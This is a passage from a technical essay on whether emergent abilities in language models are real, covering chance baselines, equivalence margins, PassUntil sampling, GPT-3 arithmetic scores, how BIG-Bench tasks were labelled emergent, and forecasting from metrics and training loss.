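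Statisticians solve this problem with an equivalence margin, a difference from chance that the evaluator decides in advance to treat as negligible. Let δ be this margin. Let u be the highest true accuracy that is still compatible with the score, meaning that a model with accuracy u would score this low only 5% of the time. Similarly, let l be the lowest compatible true accuracy. The evaluator also chooses a second margin, Δ, at least as large as δ, for what counts as well above chance. The verdict is then

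- near chance if u < c + δ;
- well above chance if l > c + Δ;
- undecided otherwise.

Suppose a model scores exactly 25% on four-option questions and the margin δ is 5 points. With 32 questions, u is about 40%, and with 100 questions it is about 33%. Both are above 30%, so the verdict is undecided even though 25% is the score expected from guessing. With 1,000 questions, u is about 27% and the model counts as near chance. If the model is guessing, the evaluator needs about 460 questions to have an 80% chance of reaching the near-chance verdict. The number rises to about 2,900 for a margin of 2 points and about 11,600 for a margin of 1 point.

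GPT-3 scored 26% on college chemistry, one of the MMLU subjects. This is close to the 25% expected from chance, but the subject has only about 100 questions, so the score is also compatible with a true accuracy of 34%. The 13-billion-parameter model also scored 26.0% on the full benchmark, which is much stronger evidence of near-chance performance because the benchmark has 14,079 questions. If every question has equal weight, the upper confidence limit u is below 27%, so the model is near chance under a margin of 2 points.

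Statistical significance alone is a poor guide to whether a score is well above chance. The 13-billion-parameter model's 26.0% on MMLU is only one point above the 25% expected from guessing. But MMLU has so many questions that this gap is more than two standard deviations, and fewer than one guesser in 100 would score as high. The model is therefore better than chance by the usual significance test. The 175-billion-parameter model, at 43.9%, is well above chance for any margin Δ up to about 18 points.

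The evaluator has to choose both margins before seeing the scores. If a small model scores 31% where guessing scores 25%, someone who hopes to find emergence can choose a margin of 8 points and count the score as near chance, while someone who doubts it can choose 3 points and count it as above chance. The margins should depend on what difference would matter to the people using the result. They should also depend on the task, because 5 points is a small gain on a two-way question and a very large one where guessing scores 0.1%.

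### Asking more questions

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some apparent flat stretches come from tests with too few questions. They define resolution as the smallest amount by which a score can change, which is one divided by the number of questions. One more correct answer adds 3.1 percentage points on a 32-question test and 0.05 on a 2,000-question test.

Resolution matters most for generated answers, where a model can have some skill and still almost never get a whole answer right. For example, suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 20% of the time, independently. It would then get the whole answer right 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of the time, or about once in 3,100 questions. It would score zero on a 100-question test about 97% of the time.

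To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models that OpenAI offered through its paid interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. They kept exact match as the scoring rule and generated additional test problems. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. It also fell by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit in the answer, as the calculation above would predict. (A separate experiment changed the scoring rule instead of the test size.)

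How much this counts against emergence depends on what "not present" means. If it means scoring exactly at chance, both abilities were already present at 350 million parameters, and neither emerged within the range tested. If it means scoring within some margin of chance, a model that succeeds a few times in 1,000 still lacks the ability. Wei and colleagues wrote "near-random", which favours the second reading, but without a margin it is unclear which scores above chance count as absent.

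The claim that every model beat chance also depends on the floor, especially for multiplication, where always answering 0 can score almost 2%. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on 2,000 multiplication problems, with 50 worked examples in the prompt. The 125-million-parameter model solved 1.35%, less than this floor. The next three sizes scored between 2.7% and 2.9%, two to three standard deviations above it, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 4.25%, which is clearly better. An evaluator who used zero as the floor would have concluded that all five models could do some multiplication.

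### Sampling more answers

Longer tests are only one way to measure a small success rate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, keep the same questions and let the model answer each one many times. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

1. Sample an answer to the question at random from the model's probabilities, and check whether it is right.
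2. Repeat until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
3. If this took K samples, estimate the success rate on that question as r/K.
4. Stop at an upper limit, such as 100,000 samples, if too few answers have passed.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. On some tasks, the smallest models would have scored zero on an ordinary test. Using PassUntil, the researchers measured success rates of about 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily as the models grew.

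The method measures how likely a model is to give the right answer when sampled, while ordinary scores often count only its single most probable answer. A model can be wrong on every question by the ordinary score and still give the right answer in 10% of random samples. Even a model that is right once in 1,000 tries could be very useful to someone who can check answers easily, for example by running code against tests, but not to someone who asks a question once and needs to trust the answer.

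PassUntil works only if guessing almost never succeeds. Hu and colleagues say that it does not apply to multiple-choice questions, because the 25% success rate from guessing would hide any small improvement. They also removed film titles that are common words, such as "it", from a task in which the model names a film from a row of emojis. The chance rate is easier to overlook in Date Understanding, another of their tasks, which asks for a calendar date. Picking any day of the right year gives the correct answer about once in 365 tries (0.27%), so a success rate of 10⁻⁵ would be far below chance. In a pilot test, they let four existing small models answer up to 10,000 times and found that most questions eventually received a correct answer. On the date questions, random guessing would almost certainly produce a correct answer within that many tries too.

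The estimate itself also needs care. Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, which means that it is the success rate that makes the observed result most probable. But when r = 1 its average over many repetitions is too high. If p is the true rate, and the upper limit is ignored, the average of 1/K is

- p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

Sampling a model until it gets r correct answers, then dividing r by the number of samples K, overestimates its success rate on average. If sampling stops at the first success, the average estimate is about 4.7% for a question the model solves 1% of the time, and more than ten times too high for one it solves once in 100,000 attempts. The error is proportionally larger for weaker models, so small models look closer to large ones than they are. Stopping after two successes reduces the error to a factor of about two, and then using (r − 1)/(K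 − 1) instead of r/K removes it. The error affects the size of the estimated rates, but not the finding that small models sometimes succeed.

The method's resolution, which Berti and colleagues describe as theoretically infinite, is limited by how many samples the evaluator can draw. With a cap of 100,000 samples, the 3/N bound applies again, so if none of them is right, the true rate on that question is probably below 0.003%.

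### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues published enough detail on GPT-3's arithmetic to apply these methods to a case from the 2022 survey. They generated 2,000 addition problems from random pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 999 and gave all eight models the same problems. Each prompt contained 50 worked examples, and only an exact answer counted. The best pure guess scores 0.1%, or about 2 correct answers.

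The table gives each model's few-shot score. The last column gives the range from l to u, the lowest and highest true accuracies compatible with that score.

| Parameters | Correct out of 2,000 | Score | Compatible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% | 0.04% to 0.39% |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% | 0.23% to 0.78% |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% | 0.13% to 0.59% |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% | 0.31% to 0.91% |
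| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% | 0.46% to 1.15% |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% | 0.58% to 1.33% |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.40% | 7.4% to 9.5% |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% | 78.9% to 81.8% |

The paper's main text gives 80.2% for the largest model. The 6.7-billion-parameter model is the largest that lacks the ability, according to Wei and colleagues. It got 18 answers right, while the best guessing strategy would average 2 and would get 18 or more less than once in a billion attempts. Every model except the smallest does significantly better than guessing at the usual 5% level.

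The size at which the ability emerges depends on how far above the floor a model has to score. For each threshold, the table below lists the smallest model whose whole compatible range lies above it.

| Line that the true accuracy must exceed | Smallest model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the floor) | 350 million |
| 0.5% | 6.7 billion |
| 5% | 13 billion |
| 50% | 175 billion |

The answers differ by a factor of 500 in parameter count, although they all use the same 2,000 problems and scoring rule. More test problems would narrow the ranges in the last column of the first table but would not help anyone choose between the lines.

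Scoring above chance does not prove that the small models can add, because they may have memorised some answers. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 test problems, written either with a plus sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. They conclude that the model could have memorised only a trivial share of its correct answers. That is true of the largest model, which answered 1,608 problems correctly, and of the 13-billion-parameter model, which answered 168. But the 6.7-billion-parameter model answered only 18 correctly, so memorising those 17 problems could account for nearly all of its score. An evaluator could find out whether the model memorised them by removing the 17 problems and scoring the models again.

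Partial skill could also produce the small models' scores. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's 0.90% is close to the 1% a model could score by adding only the hundreds digits, and the 13-billion-parameter model's 8.4% is close to the 10% it could score by getting every digit but the last. These matches may be coincidences, because many other mixtures of skill and error would give the same totals. Examining the wrong answers would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that adds only the hundreds digits makes different mistakes from one that misses the last digit.

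Where to draw the line therefore depends on what the evaluator means by the ability. If it means any skill at three-digit addition, the line belongs just above the floor, and the ability appears somewhere between 350 million and 13 billion parameters, depending on how much of the small models' success was memorised. If it means adding three-digit numbers reliably, the line has to be above the 19% that a partial strategy can reach, and only the 175-billion-parameter model passes it. The survey lists 13 billion, which fits the point where the score first becomes visible on a plot running from 0% to 100%, on which 0.90% looks the same as zero.

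## How the 2022 authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their scaling curves to learn which kinds of task tend to be emergent, and they published the label for each one. To do this, they had to decide what counted as near chance and what counted as well above it for every task. Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which became a standard list, takes 67 of its 137 examples from these labels.

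Wei and colleagues applied the chance criterion by hand, without a numerical cutoff. They thought any rule for "near-random" would be subjective, so two of the sixteen authors judged the tasks together.

### The five groups

Each task appears in only one group. If it had already emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, it does not count again for PaLM.

| Group | Tasks | Share | What the curve has to look like |
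|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% | Performance improves predictably with scale |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% | Near random, then substantially above it with a large model from one of these families |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% | Near random for all earlier models, then above it with a PaLM model of 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters |
| Flat | 45 | 21% | No model does better than random |
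| Other | 40 | 19% | None of the above |

In the last group, models beat chance on 27 tasks but did not improve with scale, and on 5 tasks they got worse with scale. Another 3 tasks had too few questions, 3 had incomplete results, and 2 were unusual in other ways.

The description of the smooth group does not mention chance. A curve that starts at chance and climbs a few points with each larger model could belong there, so an emergent curve is distinguished by its flat stretch and the size of its rise. Judging that takes several models on either side of the threshold, and the data often include only one above it. According to Wei's blog post, performance on 48 of the 67 emergent tasks first rose above random at the largest model of a family: 15 with GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 8 with LaMDA at 137 billion and 25 with PaLM at 540 billion. For most of these tasks, there was no larger model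 from the same family to confirm the rise. In some cases, results from a second family confirmed it. For example, GPT-3 and LaMDA both improved on converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

Three tasks have the opposite problem because the first model to succeed on them was PaLM with 8 billion parameters, the smallest in its family. The flat part of the curve therefore comes entirely from other families. PaLM 8B has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3 and took about an eighth of the compute to train. On these tasks, as on the 14 that emerged with PaLM at 62 billion parameters, a smaller model succeeded where larger ones had failed.

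The totals count tasks submitted to BIG-Bench, and several tasks can test the same ability. For example, the smooth group contains five versions of "simple arithmetic" in different formats. Wei and colleagues found that tasks with the keywords "arithmetic" and "mathematics" were emergent relatively rarely, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic. Counting five near-copies of a smooth task would lower the share of emergent tasks under those keywords. They also included keywords with as few as five tasks, where relabeling one task changes the share by 20 percentage points. They concluded that there were no clear trends.

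### What two people agreeing shows

The two authors "agreed with confidence on all the tasks labeled as emergent", so their list of 67 tasks is probably cautious by their own standard.

Agreement reached by working together does not show how reliable the labels are, meaning how often another person looking at the same curves would choose the same ones. Measuring that requires two people to label the tasks separately and someone to compare their lists before they discuss them. Two people who work together produce one list, which would look the same whether they saw the same thing in every curve or one persuaded the other.

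Even separate lists would need a correction for chance agreement. If two people each labeled 67 of the 210 tasks emergent at random, both would say "emergent" on about 10% of the tasks and "not emergent" on about 46%. They would agree more than half the time, with a Cohen's kappa of about zero.

Wei and colleagues claim agreement between the two authors only for the emergent tasks, not for the 58 smooth tasks or the 45 flat ones. Some borderline cases of emergence on which the two disagreed may therefore be in the other groups. Wei and colleagues also give no margin for the flat label. They set aside three tasks for having too few questions but do not state a minimum. "Logical arguments", with 32 questions, counts as emergent.

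Publishing every label makes up for some of this, because anyone can check them against the curves.

### Arithmetic, TruthfulQA and Periodic Elements

Three tasks show how much a label can depend on choices that have little to do with the model's ability.

Arithmetic is one of two unusual tasks in the last group. Wei and colleagues note that it is emergent at 1 billion parameters, "which is none of the above categories". The definition sets no minimum size, so it does not exclude arithmetic, but the way they drew up the groups does. They describe the group for GPT-3 and LaMDA as covering tasks that stayed near random until the largest model of either family, but it also includes two that emerged with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The lower limit was therefore somewhere between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, and they do not explain it. By the definition alone, 68 tasks would be emergent.

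TruthfulQA is among the 27 tasks on which models beat chance without improving with scale, yet Wei and colleagues also list it as emergent for Gopher at 280 billion parameters. The Gopher result comes from a multiple-choice version. Wei and colleagues do not state the format of the BIG-Bench version, and chance levels differ widely between versions of TruthfulQA. The two classifications may also be based on different models, since the group names include GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM but not Gopher.

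The choice of models is probably not the whole explanation. In the comparison that includes Gopher, GPT-3 does no better than random at any size, but under the BIG-Bench label, models do better than random. If those models included GPT-3, this would point to a difference in format, scoring or baseline between the two versions, though the published material does not show which.

Periodic Elements is in the smooth group, but Schaeffer and colleagues show its curve as a "published emergent ability". They credit the curve to the paper that introduced BIG-Bench, not to the 2022 survey. The BIG-Bench paper had its own measure of sudden improvement, called breakthroughness. Berti and colleagues report that Periodic Elements scored high on it, along with figure-of-speech detection and modified arithmetic, two tasks that Wei and colleagues labeled emergent.

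The two labels therefore come from different rules. Schaeffer and colleagues plot a "normalized score" on an axis that ends at about 20. On BIG-Bench's normalized scale, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 0 means poor performance and 100 means very good performance. If the plot uses this scale, even the best model did badly, and a rise that looks steep on a short axis could easily look like gradual improvement on a longer one. Wei and colleagues give no reason for their label, so this is only a possible explanation, and the breakthroughness formula suggests another.

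### A formula without a chance level

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out the two measures from the BIG-Bench paper. Let y₁, y₂, … be the scores of the models in order of size, and let zᵢ = yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ be the step from one model to the next. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

- linearity = I / √(mean of zᵢ²);
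- breakthroughness = I / √(median of zᵢ²).

If every step is the same size, the two measures are equal. If most steps are tiny and one is huge, the mean is large but the median stays small, so breakthroughness is much higher than linearity.

GPT-3's scores on MMLU were 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9%. The changes between consecutive scores are −1.0, 1.1 and 17.9 points, and I, the difference between the highest and lowest scores, is 19.0. Linearity is about 1.8 and breakthroughness about 17, which fits the conclusion that the ability emerged.

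If all four scores were 30 points higher, the smallest model would score 55.9%, far above chance, and the ability would not count as absent under the 2022 definition. Both measures would stay the same, because they depend only on differences between scores. A task can therefore have high breakthroughness without a flat stretch at chance. Periodic Elements may be such a task.

Breakthroughness is also sensitive to noise in the small models' scores. If the first three scores had been 25.0%, 25.1% and 25.0%, the typical step would have been 0.1 points, and breakthroughness would have been 189 instead of 17, even though the largest model's score and any sensible judgment of the task would be the same. A longer test reduces noise in the scores of models that are guessing, so it could raise breakthroughness without any change in the models.

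Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula, under the name "emergence score", to search BIG-Bench for sudden improvements. They decided that the score only suggests emergence, so they also used the hand labels. More than 92% of those labels involve one of two scoring rules. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, also used the hand labels. They trained a small neural network to predict scores from more than 56,000 BIG-Bench results and found that it explained 94% of the variance on the emergent tasks and 95% on the rest. They excluded tasks with fewer than 100 questions, which would rule out "logical arguments".

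### Labelling the tasks again

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, came closest to repeating the sorting with an explicit rule. They tested six sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open models, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two worked examples in each prompt. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They calculated linearity and breakthroughness for each task and selected 12 with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern.

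Xia and colleagues found the two measures "not sufficient" for identifying the patterns and also checked the curves by hand. Their labels therefore depend partly on the same kind of judgement as the 2022 labels. Neither measure includes a chance level.

Comparing the two sets of labels task by task gives the following counts.

| Label from Wei and colleagues | Linear for OPT | Breakthrough for OPT |
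|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 7 | 2 |
| Emergent | 3 | 3 |
| Flat or other | 2 | 1 |

The labels match on 10 of the 18 tasks. Without the three tasks that Wei and colleagues called neither smooth nor emergent, the labels match on 10 of 15, and kappa is about 0.29, which is weak agreement. This kappa is very uncertain because there are so few tasks.

The survey classes figure-of-speech detection, "misconceptions" and "strange stories" as emergent, but they are linear for OPT. It classes "implicatures" and "human organs senses" as smooth, but they are breakthroughs for OPT. Periodic Elements was among the 74 tasks but is in neither of Xia and colleagues' lists.

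The totals differ even more. Wei and colleagues labelled 30 of the same 74 tasks emergent, while Xia and colleagues labelled 6 as breakthroughs. Most of this gap arises because 19 of the 30 emerged only with PaLM, and Xia and colleagues had no model of that kind. Of the other 11, which emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, two are breakthroughs for OPT, three are linear, and six are in neither list. Xia and colleagues were picking clear examples of each pattern, so they did not necessarily judge the six missing tasks to be non-emergent. The three linear tasks are better evidence that a label can change with the model family or the classification rule.

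Differences between model families could explain some of these conflicts, even if both groups judged their curves perfectly. To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the models, someone would have to apply both rules to the same curves.

Figure-of-speech detection has received the most varied labels. It has high breakthroughness in the BIG-Bench paper, is emergent for Wei and colleagues, and is linear for OPT. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) drops the task because its test set is too small and its scores vary too much, which is probably the best explanation for the conflicting labels. The same study tested three other BIG-Bench tasks on models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. Each plot marks the score expected from random guessing, and the study found a clear tipping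 point in all three tasks. The baseline is explicit, but readers still have to find the tipping point by looking at the curve.

Changing the prompt could also change the labels. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), Lu and colleagues (2024) found that models without instruction finetuning could not solve benchmark tasks unless the prompt contained worked examples. They attribute emergent abilities to a growing capacity to learn from such examples, which eventually becomes strong enough for a given task. If they are right, many of the 67 tasks would move to the flat group for these models when the prompt contains only an instruction. The BIG-Bench curves in Wei and colleagues' main text all come from prompts with two examples.

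*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) avoids part of the problem by labeling combinations of model family, task, metric and prompt rather than tasks alone. A combination is emergent if the small models do poorly, the large ones do well, and performance does not improve linearly with scale, which the researchers check by fitting a regression line to four model sizes. Under this scheme, the two entries for TruthfulQA would not conflict, because they would describe different combinations. The labels for Periodic Elements might still conflict, since the two groups may have been looking at the same scores.

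## What a positive result says about sharpness and predictability

In their abstract, Wei and colleagues infer from the 2022 definition that "emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models." Schaeffer and colleagues write that such abilities interested researchers because of their sharpness (a large change in performance over a small change in scale) and unpredictability (the failure of forecasts made from smaller models). A positive result under the chance criterion establishes neither property, because the criterion only compares scores with the chance level.

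The inference is sound if "extrapolating" means drawing a line through the small models' scores. When they all score about 25% on four-option questions, the line predicts 25% for the next model too. But this adds little to the observation that the curve has a flat stretch. Elsewhere in the survey, Wei and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody could have foreseen the change by examining smaller systems. Someone examining a small model can also look at the probability it gives to the right answer, its near misses and its performance after finetuning. The definition doesn't mention any of these, so only experiments can show whether they predict the change.

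### How steep the rise is

Sharpness depends on how much a score changes for a given change in scale, and the chance criterion sets no minimum for that change. GPT-3's MMLU score, which counts as emergent, rose from 26.0% at 13 billion parameters to 43.9% at 175 billion, a little under 5 points per doubling of model size. Its few-shot accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 32% at 1.3 billion parameters to 58% at 13 billion, nearly 8 points per doubling, yet Wei and colleagues call that curve smooth. MMLU may have risen faster somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but the published scores do not show it.

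A curve can also be sharp and fail the criterion. Suppose that a model scores 40% on a four-option test and a model twice its size scores 90%. Few published curves are steeper. But 40% is already 15 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so the ability was not absent in the smaller model. (If the question-blind baseline were 40%, the same two scores would meet the criterion.)

Critics have also argued that plotting scale on a logarithmic axis exaggerates the jumps. Wei replied in his 2023 post by redrawing the arithmetic curve on a linear axis, where the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible. He defends the logarithmic axis because developers scale their models by multiples, as with the PaLM models, each about 8 times the size of the last. He accepts that accuracy might well rise continuously if developers trained a model at every size, since a model with 1,000,001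 parameters would be unlikely to score 90% if one with 1,000,000 guessed at random. But he still finds it notable that the flat part of the curve does not help anyone predict the rising part. On this view, predictability matters more than sharpness.

### Five tokens in a row

Schaeffer and colleagues show with a simple model how steady progress can look like a jump. They suppose that a model's cross-entropy loss per token (a graded measure of how little probability it gives to the correct text) falls as a power of its parameter count N:

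- loss = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

Since the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, it follows that

- p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

An exact-match score requires all L tokens of the answer to be right. If the tokens are independent, the model's accuracy is

- accuracy ≈ p^L.

The table applies this to five-token answers. The fourth column gives the expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p). This is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measure with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the target.

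| Probability of a correct token, p | Loss per token | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |

With a margin of 5 points, the first two exact-match scores are near chance and the third is well above it, so the scores meet the criterion. But p and the number of correct tokens both rise steadily.

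In this idealised case, the ability is predictable too. Suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters has p = 0.2 and one with 2 billion has p = 0.32. The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.14, so α = −1/2. Extending the power law to 100 billion parameters gives p = 0.85 and an exact-match score of about 45%. An evaluator who tested the two small models on 100 questions each would most likely get an exact-match score of zero for both.

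The first of the forecast's two assumptions is that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but find that the results still resemble the published curves. Dependence between tokens can matter a great deal. If each of five tokens has a 0.5 probability of being correct, exact match could be anywhere from 0% (every answer contains an error) to 50% (each answer has either every token right or every token wrong).

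The second assumption is that one power law covers the whole range of sizes. Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's three-digit addition scores, which allow a rough check. If the formula holds, −ln(accuracy) equals L(N/c)^α, so it should fall as the same power of N across the whole range.

| Parameters | Exact match | −ln(accuracy) | Power α since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.45% | 5.40 | – |
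| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 4.71 | −0.05 |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 2.48 | −0.97 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.22 | −0.93 |

The power changes abruptly between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. A forecaster who fitted the formula to the first two rows would have predicted about 1% at 13 billion parameters and 1.7% at 175 billion. Even the most favourable values within the sampling error would raise the 175-billion forecast only to about 5%, against an actual score of 80%. Some of the small models' few correct answers may also have come from memory, which would leave even less to extrapolate from. The forecast could have failed because of the independence assumption or because of a real change in how well the models add, and exact-match scores cannot distinguish the two. Either way, p^L with a single power law does not fully explain one of the best-known cases.

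### Changing the measure

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues checked whether small models were improving in ways that the scores did not capture. They compared the error rate with the cross-entropy loss on the six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA. They reasoned that if the scores were near random, a falling loss would mean the models were improving anyway, and a flat loss would mean they were not. The loss fell on all six tasks, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters where the scores were still near random.

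On the three tasks with generated answers, however, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where the score jumped. The three classification tasks are harder to interpret because the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The average log probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially. So the part of the loss that improved steadily on those tasks had little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones.

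Their other check, rescoring three generated-answer tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, left the jumps in place. (ROUGE, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference text.) This is weaker evidence against the metric explanation than it seems, because a measure can give partial credit and still magnify a steady improvement. If a model gets each word right with probability p, independently, about p of its single words match the reference, p² of its pairs, p³ of its triples and p⁴ of its sequences of four. Ignoring the length penalty, its BLEU score is then roughly

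- (p × p² × p³ × p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5.

BLEU rises from 2% to 18% to 77% as p goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9. This is a gentler rise than for exact match on five tokens, but the curve still bends upwards. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that ROUGE-L-Sum, the version of ROUGE in BIG-Bench, is also sharp, falling steeply when the error rate per token rises from 0.05 to 0.1.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the opposite test by keeping the models' outputs fixed and replacing the measure with one that does not magnify improvements. As GPT-3 models got larger, their accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped when the answers had four or five digits, while their token edit distance improved smoothly. The LaMDA family showed emergence on some tasks under multiple-choice accuracy, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score.

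They also argue that the published cases of emergence are concentrated in a few measures. Only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures appear among the hand-labelled cases, and multiple-choice accuracy and exact match account for more than 92% of those cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use the same two measures. If that share were also about 90%, emergence would be no more common under them than under the others. Several of the 39, such as "gender minority bias score" and "targets reached", look specific to a few tasks, so counting measures instead of results exaggerates how concentrated the cases are.

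Brier scores, like accuracy, need to be compared with chance levels. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model family could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning to answer any of the questions.

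Zhengxiao Du and colleagues saw this pattern in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the Brier score improved while accuracy was still at chance, but it did not get better than 0.75 until accuracy began to rise too. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat and then rose. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that emergence persisted under a probability-based measure on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Part of the flat stretch on MMLU may still come from the format, because small models often cannot pick a letter even when they have learned something about the subject. Even so, these results suggest that graded measures don't always make a jump disappear.

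Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no previous reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Another network, which recognised handwritten digits, improved gradually, but a jump appeared when they gave credit only for getting a whole group of digits right.

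These experiments show that a measure can produce a jump without any abrupt change in the network, but they do not identify which of the published jumps arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper does not claim that language models cannot display emergent abilities. Stanford HAI's news article about the work, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), goes further, reporting Schaeffer's view that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That conclusion needs evidence that researchers can forecast with the smooth measures, which a smooth curve drawn after the models exist does not provide.

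### Wei's replies

Wei answered the metric argument in 2023 with three points. The first is that users often want exact answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would not help test whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

This is a good reason to keep measuring exact match and to care about the scale at which a model starts to succeed. It doesn't support the "thus", because a measure's usefulness doesn't affect whether anyone can forecast it. Schaeffer and colleagues could accept the point and still say that p predicts when p⁵ will become useful.

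Wei also argues that changing the measure does not smooth every curve. The loss for modified arithmetic is only slightly smoother than the error rate. For transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss still has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend and would be hard to predict.

The third point matters most for predictability. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute measure would be "very significant" if researchers could use it to predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. In the successful forecast he describes, a researcher would take the accuracy and loss of several small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert that loss into an accuracy. He notes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviour was unpredictable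 from models with half the compute. GPT-3's three-digit addition is an example of the unpredictable kind, because the 13-billion-parameter model took only about twice the compute of the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

### Forecasting from training loss

One way to take up Wei's challenge is to compare models by training loss instead of size. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted each score against the model's average loss on its training text. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so the points for each task fell on a single curve.

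On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of them), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher training loss and present in models with lower loss.

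The threshold converts into a size. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss follows

- L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and N₀ and a are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss drops below η, it appears when

- N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a).

This would allow forecasts if researchers knew η in advance, but Du and colleagues found it by looking at models that had already crossed it. They suggested that harder tasks have thresholds, but had no explanation that would predict 2.2 for these four. Still, a known threshold could save a lot of compute. Because performance at a given loss does not depend on model size, a small model trained on a lot of text might locate the threshold for a larger one. In their experiments, the models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, all began to score above chance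 at about the same loss. None of 28 other models, which had up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer, clearly scored above chance.

The loss value of 2.2 does not apply to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens. Berti and colleagues add that the relationship between training loss and performance can break down completely on material unlike the training data.

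Loss on a general body of text is also a different quantity from the loss on a particular question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how the second kind of loss turns into accuracy and where the connection with compute weakens. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a score tracked training compute across the models in a family, and then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75. On ARC Challenge, they found the following:

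1. For the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model might write, about 90% of questions passed.
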